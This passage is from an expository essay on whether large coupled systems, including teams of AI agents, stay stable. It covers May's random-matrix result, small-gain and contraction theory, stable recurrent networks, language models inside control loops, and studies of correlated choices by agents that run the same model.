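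The exact argument uses eigenvalues. Baron (2026) shows in the lecture notes *Random matrix theory* that for large n the eigenvalues of the coupling matrix evenly fill a disc in the complex plane, centred on zero with radius σ√(nC). Self-damping subtracts 1 from every eigenvalue, which moves the disc one unit to the left. In continuous time, disturbances die out if every eigenvalue has a negative real part, so the whole disc must lie to the left of zero. This requires σ√(nC) < 1.

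A system of 100 modules with σ = 0.3 is stable at a density of 0.1, where σ√(nC) is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, but unstable at a density of 0.2, where it is 0.3 × √20, or 1.34. The limit is a density of 0.11, or about eleven connections per module. Because the formula becomes exact only as n grows, a particular network of 100 modules with σ√(nC) at 0.95 could still be unstable.

The limit of eleven connections per module stays the same at any size. A system of 10,000 modules with the same σ can therefore have a density of only 0.1 per cent, and the critical density keeps falling as systems grow rather than levelling off as Gardner had expected. Weaker couplings raise the limit considerably, because the number of connections per module, nC, must be below 1/σ². Reducing σ from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the limit from eleven to a hundred. Kauffman's threshold for random Boolean networks likewise depends on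 the number of connections multiplied by a measure of their strength.

A system can have many more modules and remain stable if the signs of its couplings are random. In the earlier example, each module keeps 80 per cent of its deviation at each step, and all the modules push one another in the same direction with a strength of 0.01. That system is unstable with more than 21 modules. If each coupling is instead +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the disc of eigenvalues has a radius of 0.01√n, which must be less than the remaining 0.2, so the limit is about 400 modules.

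May's result applies only near a fixed point, where almost any system behaves like a linear one, so he did not need to know the equations of any particular system. To apply his criterion to a team of agents, one would first have to find a steady way of working to serve as the fixed point, then change one agent's output slightly and measure how much the others change, relative to how quickly they recover by themselves. Most teams are also far too small for the formula to be accurate. For Gardner's systems, whose average self-damping was 0.55, it puts the limit for stability at fewer than one connection per variable, but the limit in his simulations was 1.3 to 1.5.

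### The signs and distribution of the couplings

In May's systems, one module's effect on another is unrelated to the second's effect on the first, but in designed systems the two are often related. For example, a reviewer is meant to counteract the coder. *Stability of Ecological Systems* (Chen, Wang and Liu, 2023) gives stability criteria for several such cases, with normally distributed coupling sizes.

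If one member of every connected pair pushes the other up and is pushed down in return, as with prey and predator, the limit on σ√(nC) rises from 1 to π/(π − 2), or about 2.75. If the two members of each pair push each other in the same direction, up in some pairs and down in others, the limit drops to π/(π + 2), or about 0.61. For 100 modules with σ = 0.3, the first arrangement is stable up to a density of 84 per cent and the second only up to 4 per cent. As in the two-module examples, a disturbance comes back with its sign reversed in the first arrangement and reinforced in the second.

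If all the couplings push upwards, they no longer cancel, and the total influence on a module grows in proportion to the number of its connections instead of the square root of that number. For 100 modules with a σ of 0.05, a system with a mixture of upward and downward pairs is stable at any density of connections, but one with only upward couplings becomes unstable at a density of 25 per cent. Agents that readily adopt one another's claims may be coupled in this way. Baron shows that in this kind of instability the modules move away from the fixed point in the same direction, whereas in his example of instability from random couplings they oscillate in no common direction.

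The distribution of connections matters too. If every connection carries influence both ways, p is the average number of connections per module and s² is the variance of that number divided by p², Baron gives the condition

pσ²(1 + s²) < 1.

With σ = 0.3 and ten connections for every module, the left-hand side is 0.9 and the system is stable. If half of the modules have five connections and the other half have fifteen, the average is still ten, but s² is 0.25 and the left-hand side rises to 1.125, so the system is unstable with the same number of connections. The star in the previous section was less stable than the ring for a similar reason. These conditions assume large networks with many connections per module, so for a small team they indicate only which arrangement is riskier.

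### When dividing a system into modules helps

May himself suggested that a system divided into blocks might be more stable than an undivided one. Using Gardner and Ashby's computations, he compared communities of twelve species at a connection density of 15 per cent with communities divided into three separate blocks of four species, each at a density of 45 per cent. He put the chance of stability at essentially zero for the undivided communities and 35 per cent for the divided ones.

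Gardner's data support the figure of 35 per cent. Of his four-variable systems, 73 per cent were stable at a density of 42 per cent and 65 per cent at a density of 50 per cent. A block at 45 per cent should therefore be stable about 70 per cent of the time, which gives a chance of 0.7³, or 34 per cent, that all three blocks are stable. The figure of essentially zero is less well supported. Gardner's 1968 report has no results for systems of more than ten variables, and three quarters of his ten-variable systems were stable at a density of 17 per cent. A slightly larger system at 15 per cent should not be so much less likely to be stable, so the advantage of the blocks is probably smaller than May's comparison suggests.

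May's formula predicts no advantage from dividing the system into blocks, because the product nC is 12 × 0.15 = 1.8 for the undivided system and 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 for each block. With Gardner's coupling strengths, both are above the limit, and the blocks are often stable only because the formula is too strict for systems of four. Adding more blocks soon removes the benefit. If each block has a 0.7 chance of being stable, the chance that ten are all stable is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. A designer can avoid this problem by testing each block and replacing the ones that fail, which is Simon's argument for stable subassemblies.

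May's blocks were separate, but modules that work together need some connections between them. Jacopo Grilli, Tim Rogers and Stefano Allesina studied connected modules in 2016. Chen and colleagues report that Grilli's team measured modularity by counting the connections inside modules, subtracting the number expected by chance, and dividing by the total number of connections. May's three blocks would score about 0.73 on this measure. A negative score means that most connections run between groups.

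Modularity moderately stabilised the system when the modules were similar in size and the average influence between variables was negative. The effect was stronger when the two influences in a pair tended to have opposite signs. Placing most connections between groups rather than within them was highly destabilising, except when the average influence was close to zero.

Connections between groups can make a system unstable. Suppose a system has two equal groups of modules. Each module's deviation decays at a rate of 1 on its own, and the modules it receives input from add a total influence of −2 times their average deviation. If each module receives input only from its own group, this influence opposes any deviation the group shares, so the deviation disappears faster. If each receives input only from the other group, a rise in group A pushes group B down, and the fall in B pushes A further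 up. The difference between the groups then grows at a net rate of 1 (2 from the influence minus 1 from the self-damping), so the system is unstable. Two groups of agents that share a computing budget could behave like this if each cuts back whenever the other expands.

If the average influence is zero, these group effects disappear. Moving connections from between modules to inside them then makes no difference to the stability of a large system, as long as each module keeps the same number of connections of the same strength, as May's formula implies. The simulations of modular Boolean networks do not contradict this, because they used small networks and measured how far differences spread, not whether the system returned to a fixed point.

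### From instability to chaos

May's criterion does not cover what an unstable system does next. Haim Sompolinsky, Andrea Crisanti and Hans-Jürgen Sommers answered that question for one important case in 1988. In their model of a neural network, every unit sends signals to every other through fixed random weights. Baron writes a version of it as

dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j J_ij tanh(g h_j).

Here h_i is the signal that has built up in unit i, and J_ij is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. The function tanh turns a unit's signal into an output between −1 and 1, and g sets how steeply the output rises when the signal is small.

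If all the signals are zero, they remain zero and the network stays silent. For small signals, tanh(gh) is approximately gh, so the network behaves like one of May's systems with every coupling multiplied by g. If the weights are independent with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, the silent state is stable when gσ√n is below 1. With 1,000 units, σ = 0.03 and g = 1, gσ√n is 0.95, so the network falls silent. Raising g to 1.5 increases gσ√n to 1.42, and the network no longer falls silent.

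Because no unit's output exceeds 1, the activity cannot then grow without limit, as it would in a linear system. Small signals still grow while large ones level off, which provides the stretching and folding that chaos requires. In very large networks, the activity becomes chaotic as soon as gσ√n passes 1.

Baron describes a method for forecasting the overall activity, called dynamic mean-field theory, which replaces the combined influence of all the other units on each unit with a random signal that has the same statistical properties. For very large networks, it can predict the typical size of the fluctuations and how quickly they change, but not what any single unit will do.

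The model gives AI developers a reason to watch how steeply a module responds as well as how many connections it has. But the weights in the model are random and unrelated to one another, while training adjusts the weights of a useful network together. The threshold is therefore a better guide to a network before training than after.

Sinha and Sinha, in *Evidence of universality for the May-Wigner stability theorem for random networks*, asked whether May's result applies when there is no fixed point to begin with. They simulated networks of interacting populations, which could fluctuate periodically or chaotically even in isolation. Any population that fell below zero was permanently removed. After up to 10,000 steps, the share of populations that survived was roughly proportional to 1/(nCσ²), which contains the same combination of size, density and strength as May's formula. In large networks,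 the number of survivors did not depend on the initial number of populations.

This result supports the general claim that size and coupling cause trouble, and it held for two models of population growth and two forms of coupling. However, Sinha and Sinha measured survival, and the survivors continued to fluctuate. Survival also declined gradually with complexity, so the result does not confirm May's sudden threshold.

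### Two replies to May

May's argument requires σ to stay the same as the system grows. Mazzarisi and Smerlak (2024), in *Complexity-stability relationships in competitive disordered dynamical systems*, show that in some systems growth itself weakens the couplings. In their model all variables compete, which means that each one reduces the growth of the others. A simple version is

dx_i/dt = x_i^α − x_i^β Σ_j A_ij x_j,

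in which every A_ij is positive. The exponent α determines how a variable's own growth depends on its size, and β determines how its losses to the others depend on its size.

When α = 1 and β = 1.5, and all n variables compete with equal strength but do not limit themselves directly, the system has a fixed point at which all the variables are the same size. That size is smaller when n is larger, because each variable has more competitors. Near this point, every variable has a self-damping of 0.5 for any n, while each competitor has an effect of only −1/(n − 1). If one variable rises slightly and another falls by the same amount, the difference between them changes at a rate of 1/(n − 1) − 0.5. This rate is positive for two variables, so the difference grows, but it is negative for more than three, so adding variables makes the system stable.

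When β = 1, as in the standard model of competing species, the self-damping in this example disappears and the system is unstable at any size. In general, Mazzarisi and Smerlak find that larger systems are more stable if β is greater than α and less stable if α is greater. The pattern also held in simulations with random competition strengths and when the exponents differed slightly between variables. But the result depends on the form of the equations, and Mazzarisi and Smerlak describe a related class of competitive models in which adding variables is always destabilising.

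Few AI systems clearly follow these equations, but the point about σ still applies. If an agent that receives more messages gives each one less weight, σ falls as the team grows. If σ were proportional to 1/n, σ√(nC) would be smaller in larger teams of the same density. Whether agents divide their attention this way has to be measured.

Thorne (2026), in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*, sets random matrices aside and asks how to prove that a particular system is stable. The method, which comes from the mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, is to look for a quantity that is zero at the fixed point, positive everywhere else and always decreasing as the system runs. Finding such a quantity proves that disturbances die out, so engineers call the quantity a certificate.

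The simplest candidate for a quantity that always decreases is the sum of the squared deviations. The coupling between each pair of modules has two parts. The symmetric part is the average of the two influences, (b_ij + b_ji)/2, and the remainder consists of equal and opposite influences. These opposite influences cancel out of the sum's rate of change, however strong they are. The sum therefore always decreases if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of symmetric parts is smaller than any module's self-damping. For example, if one module pushes a second up with a strength of 5 and the second pushes the first down with a strength of 5, the symmetric part is zero, so a system made only of such pairs is stable at any size and density.

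The same test is stricter than May's when the couplings are random. The largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part is about 1.41 × σ√(nC), so with a self-damping of 1, a system fails the test once σ√(nC) exceeds 0.71. When σ√(nC) is between 0.71 and 1, the system is stable, but some disturbances grow before they die out, as a brief error did in the chain of ten modules. The earlier example of 100 modules at a density of 0.1 is in this range.

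A system that fails this test may pass another that Thorne considers, which uses a sum where some modules' deviations count more than others'. Such sums can certify one-way couplings that the plain sum of squares cannot. A stronger form of the test gives a minimum rate of recovery, which distinguishes systems that return to normal quickly from those that do so very slowly.

Thorne says the approach does not invalidate May's result, which describes how certificates typically fail as unstructured systems become more complex. It changes the question to what kinds of structure let a system grow and stay stable. May described a system with only three numbers, while a certificate requires knowing the self-damping of every module and the strength and direction of every coupling, or at least bounds on them.

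## The case that stability can be guaranteed by design

Thorne's certificates apply to one system at a time. Control engineers usually want a rule for which connections are safe, so they can assemble a large system from tested modules and know in advance that it will be stable. They care less about how a typical random system behaves, because they don't have to build random systems.

### Keeping the gain around every loop below one

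The best-known rule is the small-gain theorem. Suppose module A magnifies a disturbance at most twofold, module B passes on at most 0.4 times what it receives, and each feeds the other. Let a and b be the largest deviations in their outputs, and let an outside disturbance of size d enter at A. Then

a ≤ 2(b + d) and b ≤ 0.4a,

so a ≤ 0.8a + 2d, and therefore a ≤ 10d. The loop is safe because the product of the two gains, 0.8, is below one. If B's gain were 0.6, the product would be 1.2 and the inequalities would no longer limit a. An engineer needs only one number from each module and can replace B with any other module whose gain is below 0.5.

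Each module must be input-to-state stable, which means that its deviation never exceeds the sum of two terms. One term depends on the starting state and fades with time, and the other depends on the largest input so far. For the modules in the earlier examples, which keep 80 per cent of their deviation and receive 0.3 times their input,

|x(t)| ≤ 0.8ᵗ|x(0)| + 1.5 × (largest input so far).

Each module has a gain of 1.5, so the product for two of them in a loop is 2.25 and the theorem does not guarantee stability. Couplings below 0.2 bring each gain below one, which restores the guarantee. If the modules push each other in the same direction, 0.2 is also the point at which the loop actually becomes unstable. If one pushes up and the other pushes down, the loop is stable up to a coupling of 0.6. The theorem can't be used to show this because gain measures only the size of a response, not its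 direction.

For more than two modules, engineers put the gains in a matrix, with one entry for each connection. If the gains are constant, the network is stable when the matrix's spectral radius is below one. Dashkovskiy, Rüffer and Wirth (2005), in *An ISS Small-Gain Theorem for General Networks*, extended the rule to modules whose gain depends on the size of the disturbance. In essence, their condition rules out any set of deviations in which every module receives enough from the others to keep its own deviation from shrinking. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) shows that with constant gains this condition is equivalent to a spectral radius below one, and applies the condition to neural networks.

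### What a worst-case guarantee costs

Suppose every module has k inputs, each with a gain of g. Each row of the gain matrix then adds up to kg, so its spectral radius is also kg, and the guarantee requires g to be below 1/k. If the couplings have random signs, they partly cancel, and by May's criterion a large network is almost certainly stable with g up to about 1/√k. The two limits are 0.11 and 0.33 with nine inputs per module, and 0.01 and 0.1 with a hundred.

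A designer who chooses a gain of 0.2 with nine inputs is relying on the couplings having random signs. If they do, the relevant figure is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and the network is stable, but if all the couplings push in the same direction, the figure is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 and the network is unstable. Nothing keeps the signs random in a system that developers train or instruct as a whole, so when developers cannot check the signs, it is safer to use the stricter limit, which assumes that all the couplings push the same way.

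Neither limit depends on the total number of modules. *Control Design for Topology-Independent Stability of Interconnected Systems* (Cogill and Lall, 2004) uses the same idea to design controllers for identical systems. These controllers stabilise any network in which the number of connections per system stays within given bounds, and the calculation that finds them does not grow with the network.

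Rules for small networks do not always carry over to very large ones. A chain of modules that each have a gain of 1.5 is stable at any finite length, but the error at its end grows without limit as the chain gets longer. Mathematicians study this problem using infinite networks. According to *Input-to-state stability of distributed parameter systems* (2023), one standard condition for finite networks does not guarantee that infinite ones are stable, even when all the equations are linear. *Nonlinear small-gain theorems for input-to-state stability of infinite interconnections* (Mironchenko, Kawan and Glück, 2020) showed that a spectral radius below one is enough for infinite networks with linear gains. The spectral radius is zero for a finite chain of these modules but 1.5 for an infinite one, so this condition correctly excludes the infinite chain.

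### Modules that forget where they started

Contraction theory, which Winfried Lohmiller and Jean-Jacques Slotine set out in 1998, also takes the direction of influences into account. It compares two copies of a system that start in different states and receive the same inputs. The system is contracting if the distance between the copies always shrinks at least as fast as some fixed exponential rate. For example, a module that follows x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + u(t) is contracting, because the input u cancels out of the difference between the copies, which shrinks by 20% at each step. A gap of one unit shrinks to about 0.11 in ten steps, even if the input has driven both copies far from where they began.

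A system that contracts everywhere is easier to forecast, since anyone who knows the rule and the inputs can eventually ignore the starting state. It cannot be chaotic, and under a constant input it has exactly one fixed point. But having only one fixed point means it cannot store a memory by settling into one of several stable states under the same input.

In continuous time, the usual test, like Thorne's simplest test, uses the symmetric part of the Jacobian matrix. It requires all eigenvalues of that part to be below some negative number at every state. Checking the eigenvalues of the Jacobian itself is not enough, although several machine-learning papers have claimed that it is. For example, suppose a system in discrete time has two rules. Under the first, a(t+1) = 2b(t) and b(t+1) = 0. Under the second, a(t+1) = 0 and b(t+1) = 2a(t). Both have only zero eigenvalues, and either rule alone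 removes every disturbance within two steps. But if the system alternates between them, starting with the first, a disturbance in b doubles at every step. A nonlinear system can switch between such rules as its state changes.

Engineers can also choose how to measure distance. Suppose A and B each have a self-damping of 1, and A influences B with a strength of 5. The ordinary distance between two copies of the system can grow at first, because a difference in A feeds into B. Measuring B in units ten times as large reduces the coupling to 0.5. The eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the system's matrix are then −0.75 and −1.25, so the distance shrinks from the start. The same rescaling works for longer chains and for hierarchies with bounded couplings, so contracting modules connected in one direction form a contracting system.

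Equal and opposite influences are safe in a loop at any strength, as in Thorne's test, although a pair with strengths of 5 and −5 would fail the condition of the small-gain theorem. The influences do not have to match exactly. Strengths of 5 and −4 leave a symmetric coupling of 0.5, which is weaker than a self-damping of 1.

This rule assumes that modules respond to one another continuously. In the two-module example that updates in steps, opposite couplings above 0.6 cause instability because each module reacts to the other's previous state. Agents that take turns are closer to that case. For example, a reviewer that overreacts to an old version of the code could make the next version worse.

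A system assembled by these rules is itself contracting, so it can serve as a module in a larger one. Simon assumed that stable subassemblies stay stable when joined, and contraction theory proves this for particular kinds of connection. Tabareau and Slotine, in *Notes on Contraction Theory*, added more ways to combine modules, including connecting them through a central one. *A Contraction Theory Approach to Stochastic Incremental Stability* (2007) shows that similar rules apply to modules with random noise. The typical distance between two copies with independent noise stays bounded, though it does not shrink to zero.

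### Networks built from stable networks

Kozachkov, Ennis and Slotine (2021), in *RNNs of RNNs*, provided the main demonstration that designers can use these rules in trained neural networks. A recurrent neural network, or RNN, reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal state. Kozachkov and colleagues were interested in the brain, where they considered the feedback between areas too extensive for Simon's near-decomposability, so they needed a rule that allows strong connections. Each of their modules is a small RNN that follows

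dx_i/dt = −x_i + W_i φ(x_i) + Σ_j L_ij x_j + u_i(t).

W_i contains the connections inside module i, L_ij contains the connections from module j to module i, and u_i is the outside input. The function φ turns a unit's signal into its output and has a limited slope.

For their most accurate design, they generated modules of 32 units at random, kept those that passed a test for contraction, and then left their internal connections fixed. The test does not depend on the signs of the connections, so a module can pass only if its connections are weak or few. The best modules had 3.3 per cent of their possible connections, or one or two per unit. Weakening the connections without changing their number reduced accuracy, which suggests that sparsity helped partly because it allowed the remaining connections to be strong.

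This sparsity was inside the modules. Between modules, every pair exchanged signals, and training adjusted only these connections and the input and output layers. If every module contracts in the ordinary distance, the connections between modules are

L_ij = B_ij − B_jiᵀ,

where the B matrices can contain any numbers and ᵀ swaps rows and columns. Exchanging i and j shows that the influences in the two directions are equal and opposite. Training can therefore change B freely without making the network unstable. A more general formula covers modules that contract in other distances.

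The network received each image one pixel at a time and had to classify it after the last pixel. On handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in the same way for every image, its best accuracy was 96.94 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it reached 65.72 per cent at best and averaged 64.72 per cent over ten runs. The previous record for an RNN with a claimed stability guarantee was 64.2 per cent.

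Kozachkov and colleagues also removed the constraint on the connections between modules in a larger network, and its accuracy on the digits fell from 96.7 to 47.0 per cent. In this design, the guarantee helped learning. Its effect on accuracy compared with other designs is harder to judge. S4, a sequence model without such a guarantee, scored 91.13 per cent on the photographs, but it had about 60 times as many parameters.

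In *Contraction Properties of the Global Workspace Primitive*, Ennis, Kozachkov and Slotine (2023) then varied which modules were connected. The table gives their results on the photographs for networks of 24 modules. In the hub network, one module exchanges signals with all the others, and the others do not connect directly to each other.

| Connected pairs | Trained parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
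| Random 5% | 24,074 | 34.23% |
| Hub (8%) | 34,313 | 62.59% |
| Random 50% | 142,858 | 68.91% |
| All | 293,386 | 53.62% |

All four networks are contracting by design, so they differ in how well they learned, not in whether they were stable. Five per cent of the possible pairs is about 14 connections, too few to link 24 modules into one network, whereas the hub network links them all with 23. The fully connected network had the most parameters but fitted even its training data worse than the hub network did. Most arrangements had only one run, and each run used new random modules, although three runs of the hub network differed by only about one percentage point.

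A hub network of 16 modules failed to learn without the equal-and-opposite constraint. Its training error stayed above 10²³ and its accuracy was no better than chance, so having few connections was not enough to keep it stable.

Ennis and colleagues also proved a limit for hubs whose connections are nonlinear and need not be equal and opposite. If p modules each contract at a rate of λ, and the function on the connections has a slope of at most g, the whole network contracts as long as the strength of every connection is below

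λ/(g√(p − 1)).

With ten modules, this is a third of λ/g. The limit for the star of ten modules described earlier has the same form, 0.2/√9 = 0.067. The square root appears because each outer module has only one input, and it does not depend on random signs. A designer can therefore avoid the stricter 1/k limit by choosing the topology.

Later research has made the conditions less restrictive and shown what each module must still satisfy. *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) argues that earlier tests can be too strict because they ignore some of the structure of the function φ, and derives sharper ones. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) proves that a network of RNNs can meet the paper's contraction condition only if each module meets it either alone or with its own output fed back to it in a fixed way.

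*Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) modifies a widely used kind of RNN so that it contracts, and stacks one contracting layer on another. In the first layer, the eigenvalue that must be negative never rose above −2.16 over 26,888 time steps. The proof is for continuous time, so the network uses time steps small enough for the result to still hold.

### Language models inside control loops

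Engineers can put a large language model inside a system that has its own guarantees, even though they cannot rebuild the model from contracting modules. *Large Language Models in the Loop* reviews such systems in robotics, vehicles and communication networks. It recommends having a fast conventional controller keep the physical system stable while a language model adjusts the controller's settings every few seconds or minutes. These settings can be targets, limits or the strengths of connections between subsystems. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the previous settings.

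Suppose a language model chooses the target θ for a room's temperature T, and at each step a controller closes a fifth of the gap:

T(t+1) = T(t) + 0.2(θ − T(t)).

If the model's target is always within three degrees of the ideal target, the temperature also ends up within three degrees of the ideal. The survey generalises this argument to any controller that is input-to-state stable with ideal settings. If the error in the model's settings is bounded, the system stays within some distance of the ideal target, which depends on that error and on how often the model updates the settings. The survey calls this "a design template, not a theorem", because the assumptions must be proved for each system. It found almost no published systems with such a proof.

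Stability also depends on which settings the model can change. If it could replace the factor 0.2 with 2.5, the gap would be multiplied by −1.5 at every step, and the temperature would swing more and more widely. In systems with several variables, even limiting the model to a list of approved settings may not be enough, because switching between settings that are each stable can make the system unstable, as the two alternating rules above show.

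The guarantees get weaker as the language model controls physical action more directly. When a model writes a controller, engineers can verify the controller by the usual methods before anyone uses it. When a model adjusts settings during operation, any guarantee depends on the controller beneath it. RT-2, a model that turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements, has essentially no formal guarantee.

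A language model may also decide which modules in a network communicate and how strongly. According to the survey, the protocol between the modules must enforce stability, and the model's changes are acceptable only if they preserve that guarantee. The protocol could do this by scaling down the model's proposed weights whenever the gains into a module add up to more than 0.9. The spectral radius would then stay below one whatever weights the model proposed, and the guarantee would hold even if the model kept changing them.

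### What is the gain of a module that writes text?

All these guarantees depend on a measure of how large a change is, and there is no agreed measure for text. Inserting "not" into an instruction adds three letters and reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. Researchers can convert texts into lists of numbers and measure the distances between them, but a gain is the largest possible magnification over all inputs, so testing a thousand pairs of messages shows only that the gain is at least as large as the largest magnification found.

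The gain may also have no useful upper limit. A model that must answer "approve" or "reject" can switch from one to the other after a tiny change in its input. Random sampling can produce different answers even to the same input. The survey concedes that the bound its template requires is generally unavailable. Language models can be confident when they are wrong, so their output probabilities do not reveal their true error rate.

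One reply is that the interface can provide the bound instead of the model. If software accepts only targets between 18 and 24 degrees, a room that starts in this range stays in it, whatever the model outputs. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's accuracy, but it is weaker than stability. A model that sets the target to 18 whenever the room is warm and 24 whenever it is cool could keep the temperature cycling forever. A model could also hold the room at 24 when the right temperature was 18.

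Designers can also limit actions according to the state of the system. Suppose a drone must stay at least two metres from a wall. A safety filter can limit its speed towards the wall, in metres per second, to half the remaining margin in metres. At six metres from the wall, the margin is four, so if a model outputs a speed of three, the filter reduces it to two. At three metres the limit is 0.5, and at two metres it is zero. Engineers call the function that defines the safe region a control barrier function. Similarly, in SwarmGPT, a system for drone displays, a language model proposes the drones' positions and an optimisation program corrects them.

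Software can also check proposals at run time. One system in the survey translates safety rules into formal logic and vetoes any action that would break them. Others return a failed plan to the model with the reason it failed, but often run out of allotted attempts before finding a valid plan. A statistical method called conformal prediction flags when a planner is too uncertain to proceed without help, and limits how often its plans are wrong. That limit holds for situations like those used to calibrate the method, but a feedback loop may lead the system into different ones.

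These replies work well when the system has a physical state and engineers can say which states are safe. A team of coding agents has no measure of safety equivalent to the distance to a wall. Its designers can restrict which files the agents may change, cap the number of rounds and accept only code that passes the tests. These measures limit what the team can do and what it outputs, but they do not show that the agents' exchanges will settle.

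These guarantees also cover only the connections the designer included. Two modules in a chain, each with a gain of 3, are stable together because nothing feeds back from the second to the first. If they also share a file that carries a fifth of the second module's deviation back to the first, the gain around the loop is 3 × 3 × 0.2 = 1.8, and the guarantee no longer holds.

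## The case that the connections nobody designed decide the outcome

On the fourth view, hidden connections like the shared file in the last example are common enough to matter more than the design does. Modules also compete for the same processors and budgets, many of them run the same language model, and some find ways to reach one another that their designers did not provide. Figures for density and gain that come from the design alone may then be wrong. (The sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar argument about accidents in industrial plants.)

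### Agents that share a resource

In 1988, Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg of the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center published a model of computational ecosystems, large collections of programs that choose among shared resources using incomplete and outdated information. The programs send nothing to one another, so they have no designed connections. They still interact, because a resource usually becomes less useful to each program as more programs use it.

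Suppose many agents share two servers, and f is the fraction using the first. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, α times a minute on average. It then picks the first server with a probability ρ, which depends on how many agents were using that server τ minutes ago. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, write the model as

df/dt = −α(f(t) − ρ(f(t − τ))).

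At the fixed point, the share of agents that pick the first server equals the share already using it. Let x be the deviation of f from this value, and let g be the slope of the response. If the first server's share was one percentage point too high, the share of agents that pick it when they reconsider falls by g percentage points. For small deviations,

dx/dt = −αx(t) − αg x(t − τ).

If the information is up to date, τ is zero and every deviation dies out. If it is old, agents keep leaving a server after it has stopped being overcrowded, so they overshoot. To find out when the overshooting sustains itself, substitute x = e^(λt), which gives

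λ + α + αg e^(−λτ) = 0.

Deviations stop dying out when λ becomes purely imaginary, λ = iω, which describes a steady oscillation. The real and imaginary parts of the equation are then

1 + g cos(ωτ) = 0 and ω = αg sin(ωτ).

A cosine is never below −1, so if g is less than 1, the first equation has no solution and no delay can start an oscillation. This is the small-gain condition again, since g is the gain around the loop that runs through the servers. If g is greater than 1, then ω = α√(g² − 1), and oscillation begins at a delay of

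τ = arccos(−1/g) / (α√(g² − 1)).

For g = 2, the limit is 1.21/α, so agents that reconsider once a minute on average will start to swing between the servers if their information is more than about 73 seconds old. Each full swing will take about 3.6 minutes. For g = 10, the limit for the same agents is about 10 seconds.

In this model, g is larger when agents judge the servers more accurately. If the two servers are identical, halving the typical error doubles g. Giving agents more precise but equally old figures can therefore start an oscillation. Well past the threshold, the linear equation no longer applies, and Youssefmir and Huberman note that the full model can behave chaotically.

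In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) describe a similar swing among language-model agents. In one test, 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna each had one job to complete. Server A could handle six jobs per round and server B two. When the agents could see how many requests each server had received and accepted in the previous round, all 16 first chose A. The ten that A rejected all switched to B, and the eight that B rejected all went back to A. This happened in all 12 groups. When the researchers hid the counts, most rejected agents tried A again, and the groups finished their jobs sooner.

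The traffic report made the response much steeper, even though all its information was correct. The test ended when all the jobs were done, so it doesn't show whether agents with a continuing supply of work would keep swinging.

### Rewarding different strategies

Hogg and Huberman described a remedy for chaos in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991). Each agent chooses both a resource and a strategy for using information, and more agents adopt the strategies that perform better. Strategies may differ, for example, in the age of the information they use. An almost uniform population then becomes varied, and the system moves from chaos to a stable fixed point.

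Variety helps because agents with different delays react at different times. If half the agents react half an oscillation period later than the rest, they join a server just as the others leave it, and the two reactions cancel. A wide spread of delays weakens oscillations of many periods at once. Influences also cancel in May's random systems, but there it is because they have different signs.

Youssefmir and Huberman give an example with 100 strategies, whose delays range from 5 to 45 time units. 99 per cent of the agents start with the shortest delay. By their equations, g is about 3.4, and α is 1, so oscillation begins at a delay of about 0.6, far below even the shortest delay in the example. The system is chaotic at first, but it settles once enough agents have moved to other strategies.

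The remedy has a weakness, which appeared in a simulation of 5,000 individual agents. After the system settles, every strategy earns the same, so agents have no reason to prefer one and the mix drifts at random. It can eventually drift out of the stable range. This causes a burst of instability, earnings differ again, and the reward pushes the mix back. In a smaller simulation with three strategies, faster switching made the bursts more frequent but shorter. Adding agents makes such a system calmer, though by less than the usual averaging of random fluctuations would suggest.

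Ceccatto and Huberman (1989) found in *Persistence of nonoptimal strategies* that computational ecosystems can stay in a poor arrangement for a very long time and then switch to the best one extremely fast. A long stable period is therefore poor evidence that such a system will remain stable.

### Many copies of one model

Agents that run the same language model may act alike even if nothing passes between them. A common origin is not itself coupling, but it removes much of the cancellation that keeps large systems steady. Suppose each of n agents picks one of two servers with equal probability. If they choose independently, the number that pick the first server has a standard deviation of √n/2. If any two choices have a correlation of r, the standard deviation is

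(√n/2) × √(1 + (n − 1)r).

With 100 agents, a correlation of only 0.1 between their choices raises the standard deviation of demand from 5 to about 16. With 10,000 agents, the same correlation raises the standard deviation from 50 to about 1,580. Independent choices average out in a large population, so without the correlation the standard deviation for 10,000 agents is half a per cent of the total. With it, the standard deviation stays at about 16 per cent of the total as the population grows.

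Ezaki and colleagues tested a case in which such similarity wasted capacity. Nine agents had one round left to complete their jobs, with room for six on server A and two on server B. All of them received the same text, including a record that A had just completed a job. GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, always chose A, so six jobs were completed and B went unused. If each agent had instead chosen A independently with a probability of 0.74, they would have completed an average of 7.4 jobs.

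The researchers then added a number to each agent's text without saying what it was for. Either all nine agents in a group saw the same number, or each saw a different one. Overall, the two conditions used the same set of texts, and Sol sent almost the same number of requests to A in each, 160 and 158 out of 216. But groups with a common number completed 5.12 jobs on average, compared with 7.25 for groups with different numbers. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite showed a similar gain. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 always chose A regardless of the number, and GPT-6 Luna almost always did. A designer therefore can't assume that different inputs will produce different behaviour.

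The way software describes a shared situation can also determine whether agents synchronize, as Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari found in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026). Each agent had a position on a circle and chose to move forward, stay or move back after reading where the others were. GPT agents aligned when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms. Claude agents did the opposite when the coupling was stronger. A developer who changes only the format of a status report may therefore change the coupling between the agents that read it.

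Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) contains several examples of agents acting alike in less controlled settings. In one, 30 agents running the same model started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch in the code repository the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could choose to build anything impressive, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. Although these agents could talk to one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

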